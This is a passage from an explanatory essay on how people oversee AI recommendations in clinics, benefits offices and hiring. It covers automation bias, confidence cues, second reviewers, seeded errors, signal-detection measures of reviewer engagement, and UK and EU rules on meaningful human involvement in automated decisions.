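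Noticing that a system has started to fail is different from catching one wrong answer. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice a failing system, because they can monitor results across many patients while a busy physician sees one at a time. They also suggest giving physicians better cues, such as signs of how uncertain the system is.

### A traffic light beside the recommendation

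A randomized trial with physicians in Pakistan tested cues of this kind. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases to diagnose. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation.

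The rating was the average of three language models' ratings. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the raters was the model that had supplied the recommendations. The light would be red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

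The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising for something that takes a physician a second to read, but the interval runs from a very small improvement to a large one. The treatment group got both cues, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light caused the improvement.

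It is also unclear whether the physicians were engaging with the recommendations or deferring to a second machine. A physician who sees a red light might go back to the patient's test results and work out what is wrong. Or she might reject the recommendation just because the light is red. She would still reject many wrong recommendations this way, but her only reason would be another system's output.

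The scoring gives some reason to think the physicians did more than obey the light. Under the planned scoring, physicians earned credit for the final diagnosis, for findings that support or count against each diagnosis, and for sensible next steps. A red light provides none of these. A physician who distrusted ChatGPT's answer would still have had to find a better one, or at least fall back on what she already thought.

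A clearer test would look at cases in which the light is wrong, such as when a flawed recommendation gets a green light. If physicians with the light accept the recommendation more often than physicians without one, they are deferring to the light. If both groups catch the error equally often, the light probably isn't replacing the physicians' own examination. The 7.6-point gain combines performance across cases, so it can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

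The lights may also work less well on errors that nobody planted. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, and GPT-5.1 might have given the planted errors low ratings because it would not have made them itself. A model may be confident in its own mistakes, and other models trained on similar material may share them. The physician would then see a reassuring colour on the errors she most needed help with.

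Even always deferring to the light could be worthwhile if it were accurate enough, just as following good software can be. But the hospital would then be using one automated system to check another's recommendation, and it should test the two together before calling the physician the safeguard.

### Showing the evidence first, and asking for reasons

An office could also have the software gather the evidence but hold back its recommendation at first. For the late-wages claim, the screen might show two payments received in March, a payslip on page 11 and the rule on when wages count. The caseworker would then decide, and would see the recommendation afterwards or only if she asked for it. The EDPS advises auditors to consider whether delaying the recommendation works better than showing it at once.

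This differs from ordinary cognitive forcing because the software does some of the searching. In the maze experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when they could easily follow a highlighted route, which suggests that making evidence easier to check can help. Presenting the evidence before the verdict may not be enough on its own, since participants in the heart-sound experiment had the recording first and many still abandoned what they had correctly heard.

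The software's choice of evidence can also steer the decision. If it shows the bank records and leaves out the payslip, the caseworker will probably refuse the claim, even without a recommendation to do so. She may be more confident in the mistake because she reached the conclusion herself. To catch it, she would still need the whole file and a reason to look beyond the pages the software picked.

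Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has to justify only her overrides may let a wrong output stand because she isn't sure she could justify overriding it. Requiring reasons for accepting a recommendation too would treat both choices equally, but it would take more time.

The cockpit experiments offer indirect support for requiring written reasons, since students who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors. But the professional pilots didn't improve, and neither experiment tested a rule about written reasons. Much would depend on what caseworkers had to write. They would soon be filling a box labelled "reason for agreement" with "income above limit", copied from the screen. If a caseworker had to record which page shows when the man earned the 400, she would have to open the file. She would answer the same question whether she granted or refused the claim, so the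 form wouldn't favour either decision. But somebody would have to know in advance which question to put on the form, and the late-wages claim is difficult because nobody had flagged the payment.

### Adding a second reviewer

The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions, in which a second person reviews or validates the first person's decision. The two can work in sequence, with the second confirming or challenging the first's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other has chosen. The EDPS argues, without citing trial results, that working in sequence would allow more reflection and working in parallel would encourage more independent thinking.

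The benefit depends heavily on what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose a colleague with the same error rates as Okoro reviews the same 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and their mistakes are completely independent. These are the numbers of errors to expect from the pair:

| Rule | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
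| Okoro alone | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Either reviewer can override | 4.5 | 78.3 | 82.8 |
| An override needs both reviewers | 25.5 | 1.7 | 27.2 |
| A third person settles every disagreement correctly | 4.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

Letting either reviewer override the software catches most of its mistakes but introduces even more new ones, so the office ends up worse off than with no reviewers. Requiring both to agree on an override leaves 27 mistakes in total, about half of the software's 50. If the office cares mainly about wrongful refusals, it might still let either reviewer override a refusal, because the extra mistakes would be payments to people who don't qualify.

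The much better result in the last row requires the third person to examine about 98 claims without making a mistake. Assuming independence is also generous, because two caseworkers with the same training who see the same recommendation will probably miss many of the same errors. If they made identical mistakes, the office would still make 55 wrong decisions with a second reviewer.

Under parallel review, the reviewers should be less likely to make the same mistakes, especially if one of them doesn't see the recommendation. Under sequential review, the second caseworker sees both the software's answer and a colleague's approval of it, and each may assume that the other has read the file. A second approval also adds little without new evidence, as when another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test.

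### Reviewing fewer claims more closely

Fully reviewing every claim twice would double the work of an office that may not have time to do it once. The alternative is to examine fewer claims properly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select the outputs that most need human review, for example by filtering out evaluations of job applicants that were obviously fair.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides by itself when the set contains a single answer, and a person chooses when it contains several. For certain tasks, researchers have found that people and the system together are more accurate when the person's choice is restricted to the set. This could help a physician who would otherwise have dozens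 of diagnoses to consider. It offers less to a caseworker, because a set containing both "grant" and "refuse" indicates only that the software's prediction is uncertain.

Checking the kinds of claims the software most often gets wrong can uncover many more errors with the same number of checks. If the caseworker with 400 recommendations a day and time for 39 proper checks picks claims at random, she will reach only about two of the 20 wrong recommendations. If a tenth of the claims involve irregular wages, the software is wrong on 32% of those, and she spends all 39 checks on them, she will reach about 12 of the 20.

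This works only if someone can recognise the irregular claims before opening the file, and the late-wages claim looked routine. It also leaves about eight wrong recommendations that day with no real review. The EDPS raises this as a fairness problem because people whose claims aren't selected may suffer errors or bias that nobody notices. It recommends samples that represent different groups, closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and a way to use reviewers' findings to change the system. It also warns that sampling often happens after the decisions have taken effect. An office could avoid some of that harm by checking its sample before sending the letters.

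Having fewer cases may also make the work more bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which four groups of three people oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses, concentrating on borderline grades, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

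The workshops recorded how people experienced the task, not how many errors they caught. The files that need checking may not be the ones people find satisfying to check. A caseworker who chose the easy, enjoyable files might stay motivated all day and never open a 40-page one. Borderline cases are a better choice, but a wrong recommendation can also look clear-cut. So she should use a few of her 39 checks on routine claims picked at random. Otherwise, nobody may notice if the software starts getting those wrong too.

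## How to tell whether reviewers are engaging

An office that gives its caseworkers fewer claims, or hides the recommendation until they have judged the claim themselves, will want to know whether they now catch more errors. The easiest figure to take from its log is the override rate, the share of recommendations a reviewer changes. The rate doesn't show which recommendations the reviewer changed, so a manager may be wrong to read a rate near zero as rubber-stamping or a higher one as independent judgement.

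Suppose two more caseworkers, Lund and Reyes, each review the same 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a claim, 50 of which are wrong. Each overrides 50. Lund has heard that management dislikes low override rates, so he picks his 50 at random without opening a file. On average, he corrects 2.5 errors, misses 47.5 and reverses 47.5 correct recommendations, which leaves 95 wrong decisions. Reyes reads the files, corrects 40 errors, misses 10 and reverses 10 correct recommendations, which leaves 20. Marsh, who approves everything, leaves 50. Lund and Reyes have the same 5% override rate, and Marsh makes fewer wrong decisions than Lund despite having the rate that looks worst.

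*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the full range of outcomes possible at a given override rate. If software is right 95% of the time and a reviewer overrides 5% of its recommendations, she may leave anywhere from 0 to 100 wrong decisions in 1,000. The override rate is conclusive only at the extremes. A reviewer who never overrides catches none of the software's 50 errors, and one who overrides more than 100 recommendations must do worse than the software alone, because at most 50 of her overrides can be right.

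Overall accuracy can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine software that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half of its recommendations at random, so half of their decisions are right. Two redesigns each raise that accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and all their overrides are mistakes. The second redesign improves accuracy only by getting people to agree more often.

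### Spotting errors and being ready to override

Signal detection theory is a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for a system's errors. They distinguish sensitivity, how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, how inclined someone is to report an error after seeing some evidence of one.

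Calculating sensitivity requires two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right recommendations that she overrides. The measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. For Reyes, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(1.05%) is −2.31, which makes her d′ 3.15. Lund overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often, so his d′ is 0.

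| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lund | 5% | 5% | 0 | 95 |
| Okoro | 70% | 4.2% | 2.25 | 55 |
| Reyes | 80% | 1.05% | 3.15 | 20 |
| Marsh | 0% | 0% | Cannot be calculated | 50 |

We can't calculate d′ for Marsh because z has no finite value at 0%. We can't tell from his record whether he is excellent or hopeless at spotting errors.

We can picture each file as giving the reviewer some level of suspicion about the recommendation. Wrong recommendations tend to look more suspicious than right ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. The reviewer overrides when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. The usual measure of the threshold is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a higher c means she wants more evidence before she overrides.

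Okoro's careful reviews left 55 wrong decisions, compared with the software's 50. Her d′ is 2.25, so she is good at spotting errors, but her c of 0.60 is too low when 95% of recommendations are right and all mistakes matter equally. If she kept the same d′ but raised c to about 1.31, she would catch 21 errors instead of 35 but wrongly override only 7 right recommendations instead of 40, leaving about 36 wrong decisions. She mainly needs to ask for stronger evidence before overriding, rather than take a course on finding errors. If wrongful refusals do much more harm than wrongful payments, she should keep a lower threshold for overriding refusals. Lund does best by overriding nothing, because no threshold would help.

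The calculation assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong recommendations. Real reviewers may not fit this assumption, so the figure of 36 is an illustration of the principle rather than a forecast.

An office can shift people's thresholds without noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence from the AI without seeing a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold, measured by c, was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, or 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation.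 Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift.

A "hit" in that experiment meant finding a theme, not catching the AI's mistake, so the experiment measured people's threshold for the task itself. In a fraud office, a similar shift would mean more accusations on weaker evidence, even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same. Benk and Miller add that experts were as susceptible as novices. But their participants were members of the public, and "expertise" meant knowing more about this kind of puzzle, so the finding may not extend to experienced investigators.

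### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Hit rates don't show whether the recommendation changed anyone's mind. A caseworker who accepts a correct recommendation may have recognised that it was right, or she may simply have reached the same answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people record an answer before they see the advice, and then count only the cases in which the two differ:

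- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she ends with the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she keeps her right answer.

The same two measures apply to the dermatologists who rated skin lesions and the physicians who diagnosed kidney cases, because they also answered before seeing advice. Schemmer and colleagues tested their two measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with or without an explanation of the AI's verdict.

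| Participants | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 10% | 86% |
| Physicians with kidney cases | 48% | 99% |
| Hotel reviews, verdict only | 30% | 72% |
| Hotel reviews, verdict and explanation | 39% | 69% |

The physicians did better than the dermatologists on both measures. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on each. Neither measure covers cases where the person and the system make the same mistake, such as the 546 lesions that both the dermatologist and the AI got wrong.

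A change that improves one measure can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed important features, but reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. An office that tracked only relative AI reliance would have concluded that the examples helped.

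A single combined score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in the two reported comparisons. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

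Recording a first answer also changes the review it is meant to measure, because it is a form of cognitive forcing. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may become attached to their first guess, and that many real workplaces never ask for one. An office could ask for first answers on a random sample of claims to learn whether its caseworkers were abandoning right answers, as participants did in the heart-sound experiment, though they might behave differently on the other claims.

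Researchers haven't settled on one way to score this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, finds three main approaches and little research on whether they agree or are valid across fields.

### Two benchmarks for working together

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the system together do better than either would alone, so their joint result has to be compared with both. Okoro's 55 wrong decisions were fewer than the 120 that staff made before the office had the software, but more than the 50 that the software would have made alone. The pooled experiments on people and AI showed the same pattern on average.

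To find the software's score, the office must save each recommendation before anyone changes it and later establish the right answer. To find the staff's score, it needs a random sample of claims that staff decide without seeing the recommendation. Old records are a poor substitute for this sample because the staff, the rules and the mix of claims may have changed.

The sample also has to resemble ordinary work. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it would be wrong on half. People scored about 55% alone and between 54% and 56% with the AI, slightly better than the AI's 50% on those reviews. That 50% resulted from how the reviews were chosen, so it would be a misleading benchmark for the AI in normal use. An office that tested its reviewers on a batch full of the software's errors would likewise make the software look worse and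 the reviewers more useful.

A benchmark can show that reviewers fall short, but not why. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Take the caseworker who disagreed with the software on 180 claims and was right about 40 of them. Perfect choices would have left 10 wrong decisions, and two of her other results divide up like this:

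| What she does | Wrong decisions | Above the ideal 10 | From overriding too often | From picking the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides 40, and is right about 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Overrides 90 of the 180 at random | 100 | 90 | 50 | 40 |

In the first row she overrides the right number of times, so telling her to trust the software more or less would not help. In the second row, even if she chose her 90 overrides perfectly, 50 would be mistakes. The ideal of 10 is generous, since the file may not contain enough information to show who is right. Guo and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the best result that the available information allows, because that result is hard to estimate.

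They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that people relied on the AI too much when it gave explanations. The new analysis showed that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be sceptical would have done little good.

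Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained only slightly from having the participants' answers as well.

### Placing known errors among the real ones

All of these measures require someone to know which recommendations were wrong. With seeded errors, the office already knows because it created them. Seeded errors are also the most direct test of engagement.

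Airport baggage screening is the established use of planted test cases. Threat image projection software adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software then displays a message, which identifies the object as a test if the screener flagged it and shows her what she missed if she let the bag through. Airports can use the results to monitor screeners and decide who needs more training.

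Suppose the benefits office seeds 20 wrong recommendations and a caseworker catches 14, or 70%. With only 20 seeds, her true rate could be quite different. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a proportion p out of n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives roughly 48% to 85%, so she may be missing anywhere from about half of the errors to one in seven. A colleague who caught 17 of 20 would have an interval from 64% to 95%, so the office couldn't confidently say which was better. If it seeded 200 errors and the caseworker caught 140, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%. At one seed in every 200 recommendations, someone reviewing 400 a day would see 20 seeds in two weeks but would need 20 weeks to see 200. The office can get a useful average for the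 whole team much sooner than a fair score for one person.

Seeded errors measure only the share of wrong recommendations a caseworker catches. She could catch all 20 by overriding every recommendation, so the office also has to include recommendations it knows to be right and count how many of those she overrides. If managers punish her for missing seeded errors but ignore needless overrides, she has a reason to override more often without reviewing cases any more carefully.

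The seeds also have to resemble the errors that the software makes. Suppose a caseworker catches 90% of arithmetic mistakes and 30% of misapplied rules. She would catch 60% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each. But if four fifths of the software's real errors are misapplied rules and the rest are arithmetic mistakes, she catches only 42% of the real errors. The best seeds are probably past errors found through appeals, with the names and dates changed. An office can't seed a type of error it hasn't discovered, such as the late-wages mistake before somebody opened the payslip.

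Seeds are easier to remove safely at an airport, where the gun exists only on the screen. A benefits office that altered the recommendation on a real claim could end up refusing the claimant support. It would be safer to invent the claimant, stop the claim after the caseworker's decision but before any letter or payment, and keep it out of the statistics and the data used to retrain the software. In a hospital, an invented patient in the live system might lead someone to order a real drug or fill a real appointment. Using old cases in a separate test system avoids that danger, but the physicians will know they are being tested.

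Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeds. Invented claimants might have no earlier correspondence, or their files might all have the same creation date. Colleagues may also warn each other about them. The catch rate would then rise while real errors still got through. The office can check for this by asking a few caseworkers to guess which claims are seeds. If they do much better than chance without examining the recommendation, the seeds are too obvious. The office can also compare the catch rate with how often the same people caught real errors that came to light later.

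It seems fair to tell staff that some claims are seeds without saying which. Seeding may make staff more alert, partly because they see more errors. That helps while the seeding lasts, but the results may overstate how well they reviewed claims before it began or would review them if it stopped.

### Minutes, clicks and written reasons

Most offices already have weaker evidence in their logs, which is usually better for showing that someone didn't engage than that she did. Nobody can read a case carefully in four seconds, but a longer approval time is little evidence that someone did. Extra time may not help even when people spend it on the task. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation, and were not significantly more accurate. If the office sets a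 minimum time, caseworkers can wait until it has passed and then click.

A record of which files she opened is more specific. If the payslip on page 11 settles the claim and she never opened it, she can't have checked it, though she may have opened it and still missed the dates. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, and those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. The relationships were small, and they may mean only that people who already doubt a system look at its evidence. Still, an office should record visits to source documents separately from visits to the software's own explanation. A reviewer can easily fake either record by clicking through every page.

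A reviewer's written reasons are good evidence of engagement only when they cite something from the file that wasn't on the screen, such as the dates on a payslip. Even then, a language model with access to the file could have written them. In-person questions about a few randomly chosen decisions are harder to prepare for.

The office can also check whether reviewers override more often in harder cases. If 2% of recommendations are wrong when wages are regular and 32% are wrong when they are irregular, an engaged reviewer should override more often in the second group. Someone who accepts 99% in both groups probably isn't examining the irregular claims. But a caseworker who knows that irregular wages cause more errors could produce the expected pattern without reading any files, by overriding 2% of regular claims and 32% of irregular ones at random. With 900 regular claims and 100 irregular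 ones, she would make about 79 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if she accepted every recommendation. Her d′ would be 0.93 across all the claims but 0 within each group, because she knows which claims are risky but not which recommendations are wrong. The office should therefore calculate d′ separately for each type of claim.

### When nobody learns the right answer

The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, but organisations often see the outcomes of only some decisions. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Similarly, an employer can't observe how well a rejected applicant would have worked.

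In the benefits office, the right answer is usually in the file, and the problem is that nobody has looked for it. An experienced colleague can decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. Gaube and colleagues give a similar role to a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses that the hospital's software has recorded.

Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims, 60 people appeal and 30 of them win. This shows only that at least 30 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but so may people with more time and confidence. If a colleague re-examines a random 100 of the 940 refusals that nobody appealed against and finds four mistakes, the office can estimate that about 38 of the 940 were wrong. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 15 to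 92, but appeals alone would have missed all of these mistakes.

When the right answer depends on what happens later, rereading the file won't reveal it. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay. An employer could interview some rejected applicants, which costs less than hiring them but gives weaker evidence about how they would work. Such experiments would be indefensible where a mistake could seriously hurt someone, such as by releasing a defendant whom a judge considers dangerous. The bail study didn't require such an experiment because some judges were already far more lenient than others.

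Some decisions may have no single right answer. Two experienced recruiters can read the same CV and reasonably disagree. Before using recruiters' verdicts to score reviewers, an employer can have several recruiters judge the same sample independently and measure how often they agree. If they agree on only 80% of applicants, a reviewer who disagrees with one recruiter on 20% of them may be doing nothing wrong.

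Unfairness raises the same difficulty. Langer and colleagues stress that someone must choose a standard of fairness before counting missed errors. Suppose a shortlist contains far more men than women. It is unfair if the standard requires equal selection rates, but may be fair if the standard compares only applicants with similar qualifications. A reviewer who rejects the shortlist scores a hit under the first standard but possibly a false alarm under the second.

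An employer can test whether reviewers catch one kind of unfairness without knowing who would be best at the job. It can mix two made-up applications in with the real ones, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, with recommendations to interview the man and not the woman. Both applications should get the same answer, so a reviewer who accepts both recommendations has missed an error. But the employer has to space the applications far enough apart that she doesn't recognise the second, and she may then have no way to notice the difference in treatment. If so, the test has revealed a gap in what the employer shows her, and the employer needs to assign someone to compare applicants.

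## Where the law draws the line

An organisation also has a legal reason to check whether its reviewers are engaging. European data protection law has special rules for significant decisions made by software alone, and these rules do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved.

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, Article 22 applies when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically rejecting an online credit application has a similarly significant one.

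An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

### What a nominal reviewer is worth

Suppose the benefits software decided 1,000 claims with no caseworker. The office would need one of those legal grounds and would have to protect the claimants' interests. If a caseworker instead clicked "confirm" on every claim, at four seconds each, the work would take 67 minutes. If those clicks counted as human involvement, Article 22 would no longer apply to any of the claims. Checking each claim for ten minutes would take 167 hours, so the office would have an incentive to keep its reviews as short as possible.

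The man with the late wages could be worse off with this reviewer than with none. Nobody would have read his payslip, and he could no longer use Article 22 to make somebody read it. He might still have an ordinary benefits appeal, but a letter in a caseworker's name would give him little reason to suspect that she hadn't opened his file.

In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the group of EU data protection authorities, wrote in its guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expanded on this in 2019, advising that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and not "routinely" apply it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that reviewers should be confident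 that nobody will penalise them for overriding a recommendation.

The ICO also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is important because a good reviewer of accurate software will also routinely agree with it. It leaves the organisation to produce the evidence, which is sensible because the claimant cannot see the organisation's logs.

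### The British test

Parliament has since put the word "meaningful" into statute. On 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

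The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count. A regulation could therefore settle whether a particular arrangement counts without anyone measuring how well its reviewers work.

The same part of the Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Marsh, who confirms everything, had that opportunity on all 1,000 claims. A caseworker on the loop who could stop a letter before five o'clock but never did would have had it too. Parliament evidently could have used this test for benefits offices and employers, but it chose a stricter one.

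In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the stricter test. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
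- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the person should apply it to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If a caseworker receives 400 recommendations in a day, checks 39 properly and confirms the other 361 unread, those 361 decisions are solely automated under this guidance. The review must also come before the office applies the decision. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

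The ICO doesn't count a system as taking a decision if it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A benefits office could argue that its software likewise just compares income with a limit. That argument looks weak for the late-wages claim, because the software first had to evaluate which wages belonged to March, and it got that wrong.

The ICO usefully advises keeping a record of how the person was involved, but one of its examples shows how little such a record might contain. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. If she only checked that the system had counted enough late arrivals, she would not have asked whether the clock was wrong or the employee had permission to arrive late. The example would be more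 helpful if it described what she reviewed.

The guidance still appears to be in draft. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 29 May and the ICO expected to publish the final version in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator, now the Information Commission, must also write a statutory code of practice, which lawyers don't expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more weight than the guidance.

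### The manager who reads the green candidates

The ICO has also looked at how employers apply the distinction. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and chose who went forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

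Many of these tools analyse application forms and skills tests and give each candidate a "fit" score. The recruiter sets the weights, such as how much adaptability should count. Managers usually saw the scores on a dashboard. The ICO frequently found signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

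In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see each candidate's rating and full answers, and she has been trained to review all of the ratings. She reads the green candidates first, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which are therefore solely automated decisions.

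One recruitment process can therefore include both decisions that a person has meaningfully reviewed and decisions that no one has. A manager may weigh the successful candidate's profile and answers but click "reject" for another candidate based only on a score. If 200 people apply and the manager rejects the 120 rated red by the tool without looking further, the employer can truthfully say that a manager makes every selection, but those 120 people have had no meaningful review.

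Dividing her attention this way also protects the candidates the tool already favours. The manager may notice a weak candidate wrongly rated green when she reads the answers, but nobody reads the answers of a strong candidate wrongly rated red, so the employer may never learn of that mistake.

The case study also shows why formal powers aren't enough. The manager has the authority to move a red-rated candidate forward, access to the answers, and training to review every rating. She still only glances at the red-rated candidates, perhaps because she has too many applications. The ICO contrasts her with a recruiter who is meaningfully involved in each decision, because that recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can also consult CVs, before deciding.

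The study doesn't establish how common the problem is across Britain, because it covered only thirty employers and the ICO doesn't say how many decisions failed its test. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

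### Involvement before, or intervention afterwards

The ICO doesn't require employers to read every application. Employers may either involve someone meaningfully in each decision or accept that the tool decides and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. An employer that lets the tool decide must tell candidates about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

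The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, which happens afterwards at the affected person's request. The person who intervenes needs much the same authority and training as a reviewer involved from the start, and must also consider any new evidence the affected person supplies. The organisation normally has a month to act on the request, or up to three months if it is complex.

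Intervention on request takes much less work than reviewing every refusal because few people ask for it. If 60 of 1,000 refused claimants request a review and each review takes half an hour, the office needs 30 hours instead of 500. But the other 940 get no human review. The office should re-examine a random sample of them, though this won't satisfy the safeguard, which gives each person a right to ask for intervention.

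This choice is also compatible with relying on good software. The benefits office could let the software decide the 900 claims with regular wages, on which it is right 98% of the time, and give its caseworkers the other 100. A caseworker might have excellent grounds for accepting the 900 recommendations, but she would not be meaningfully involved in the individual decisions. The office would have to call those decisions automated and give claimants the safeguards, which is more honest than asking her to confirm each one.

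An EU office would find this harder, because it would first need one of the three legal grounds. The ICO describes the British change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026). Britain still has tighter restrictions for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Because the British rules make it easier for an office to admit that it has automated its decisions, they reduce its incentive to pretend that a person reviews them, but they also make it easier to have no reviewer at all.

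### When the score is already the decision

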